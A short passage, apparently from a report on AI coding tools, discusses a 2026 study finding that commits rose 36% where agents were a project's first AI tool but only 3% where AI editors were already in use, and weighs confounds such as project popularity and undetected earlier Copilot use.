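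Gains from tools adopted one after another may also overlap. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that began to use agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar projects that did not. Commits rose by 36% (95% confidence interval 23% to 51%) in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, but by 3% (−14% to 23%) in projects where developers already used an AI editor such as Cursor or Copilot. Chance alone would not easily produce a difference this large.

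Earlier tools may have already produced some of the gains, but the projects differed in other ways. Those with AI editors were more popular and received more pull requests, so new code may have faced stricter review. Agarwal and colleagues identified earlier AI use from configuration files. Developers can use suggestions without leaving such a file, so some of those in the "agent first" projects had probably used Copilot for years. If so, the 36% is partly the effect of adding an agent to suggestions, and the study can't show how much the effects of the two overlap.
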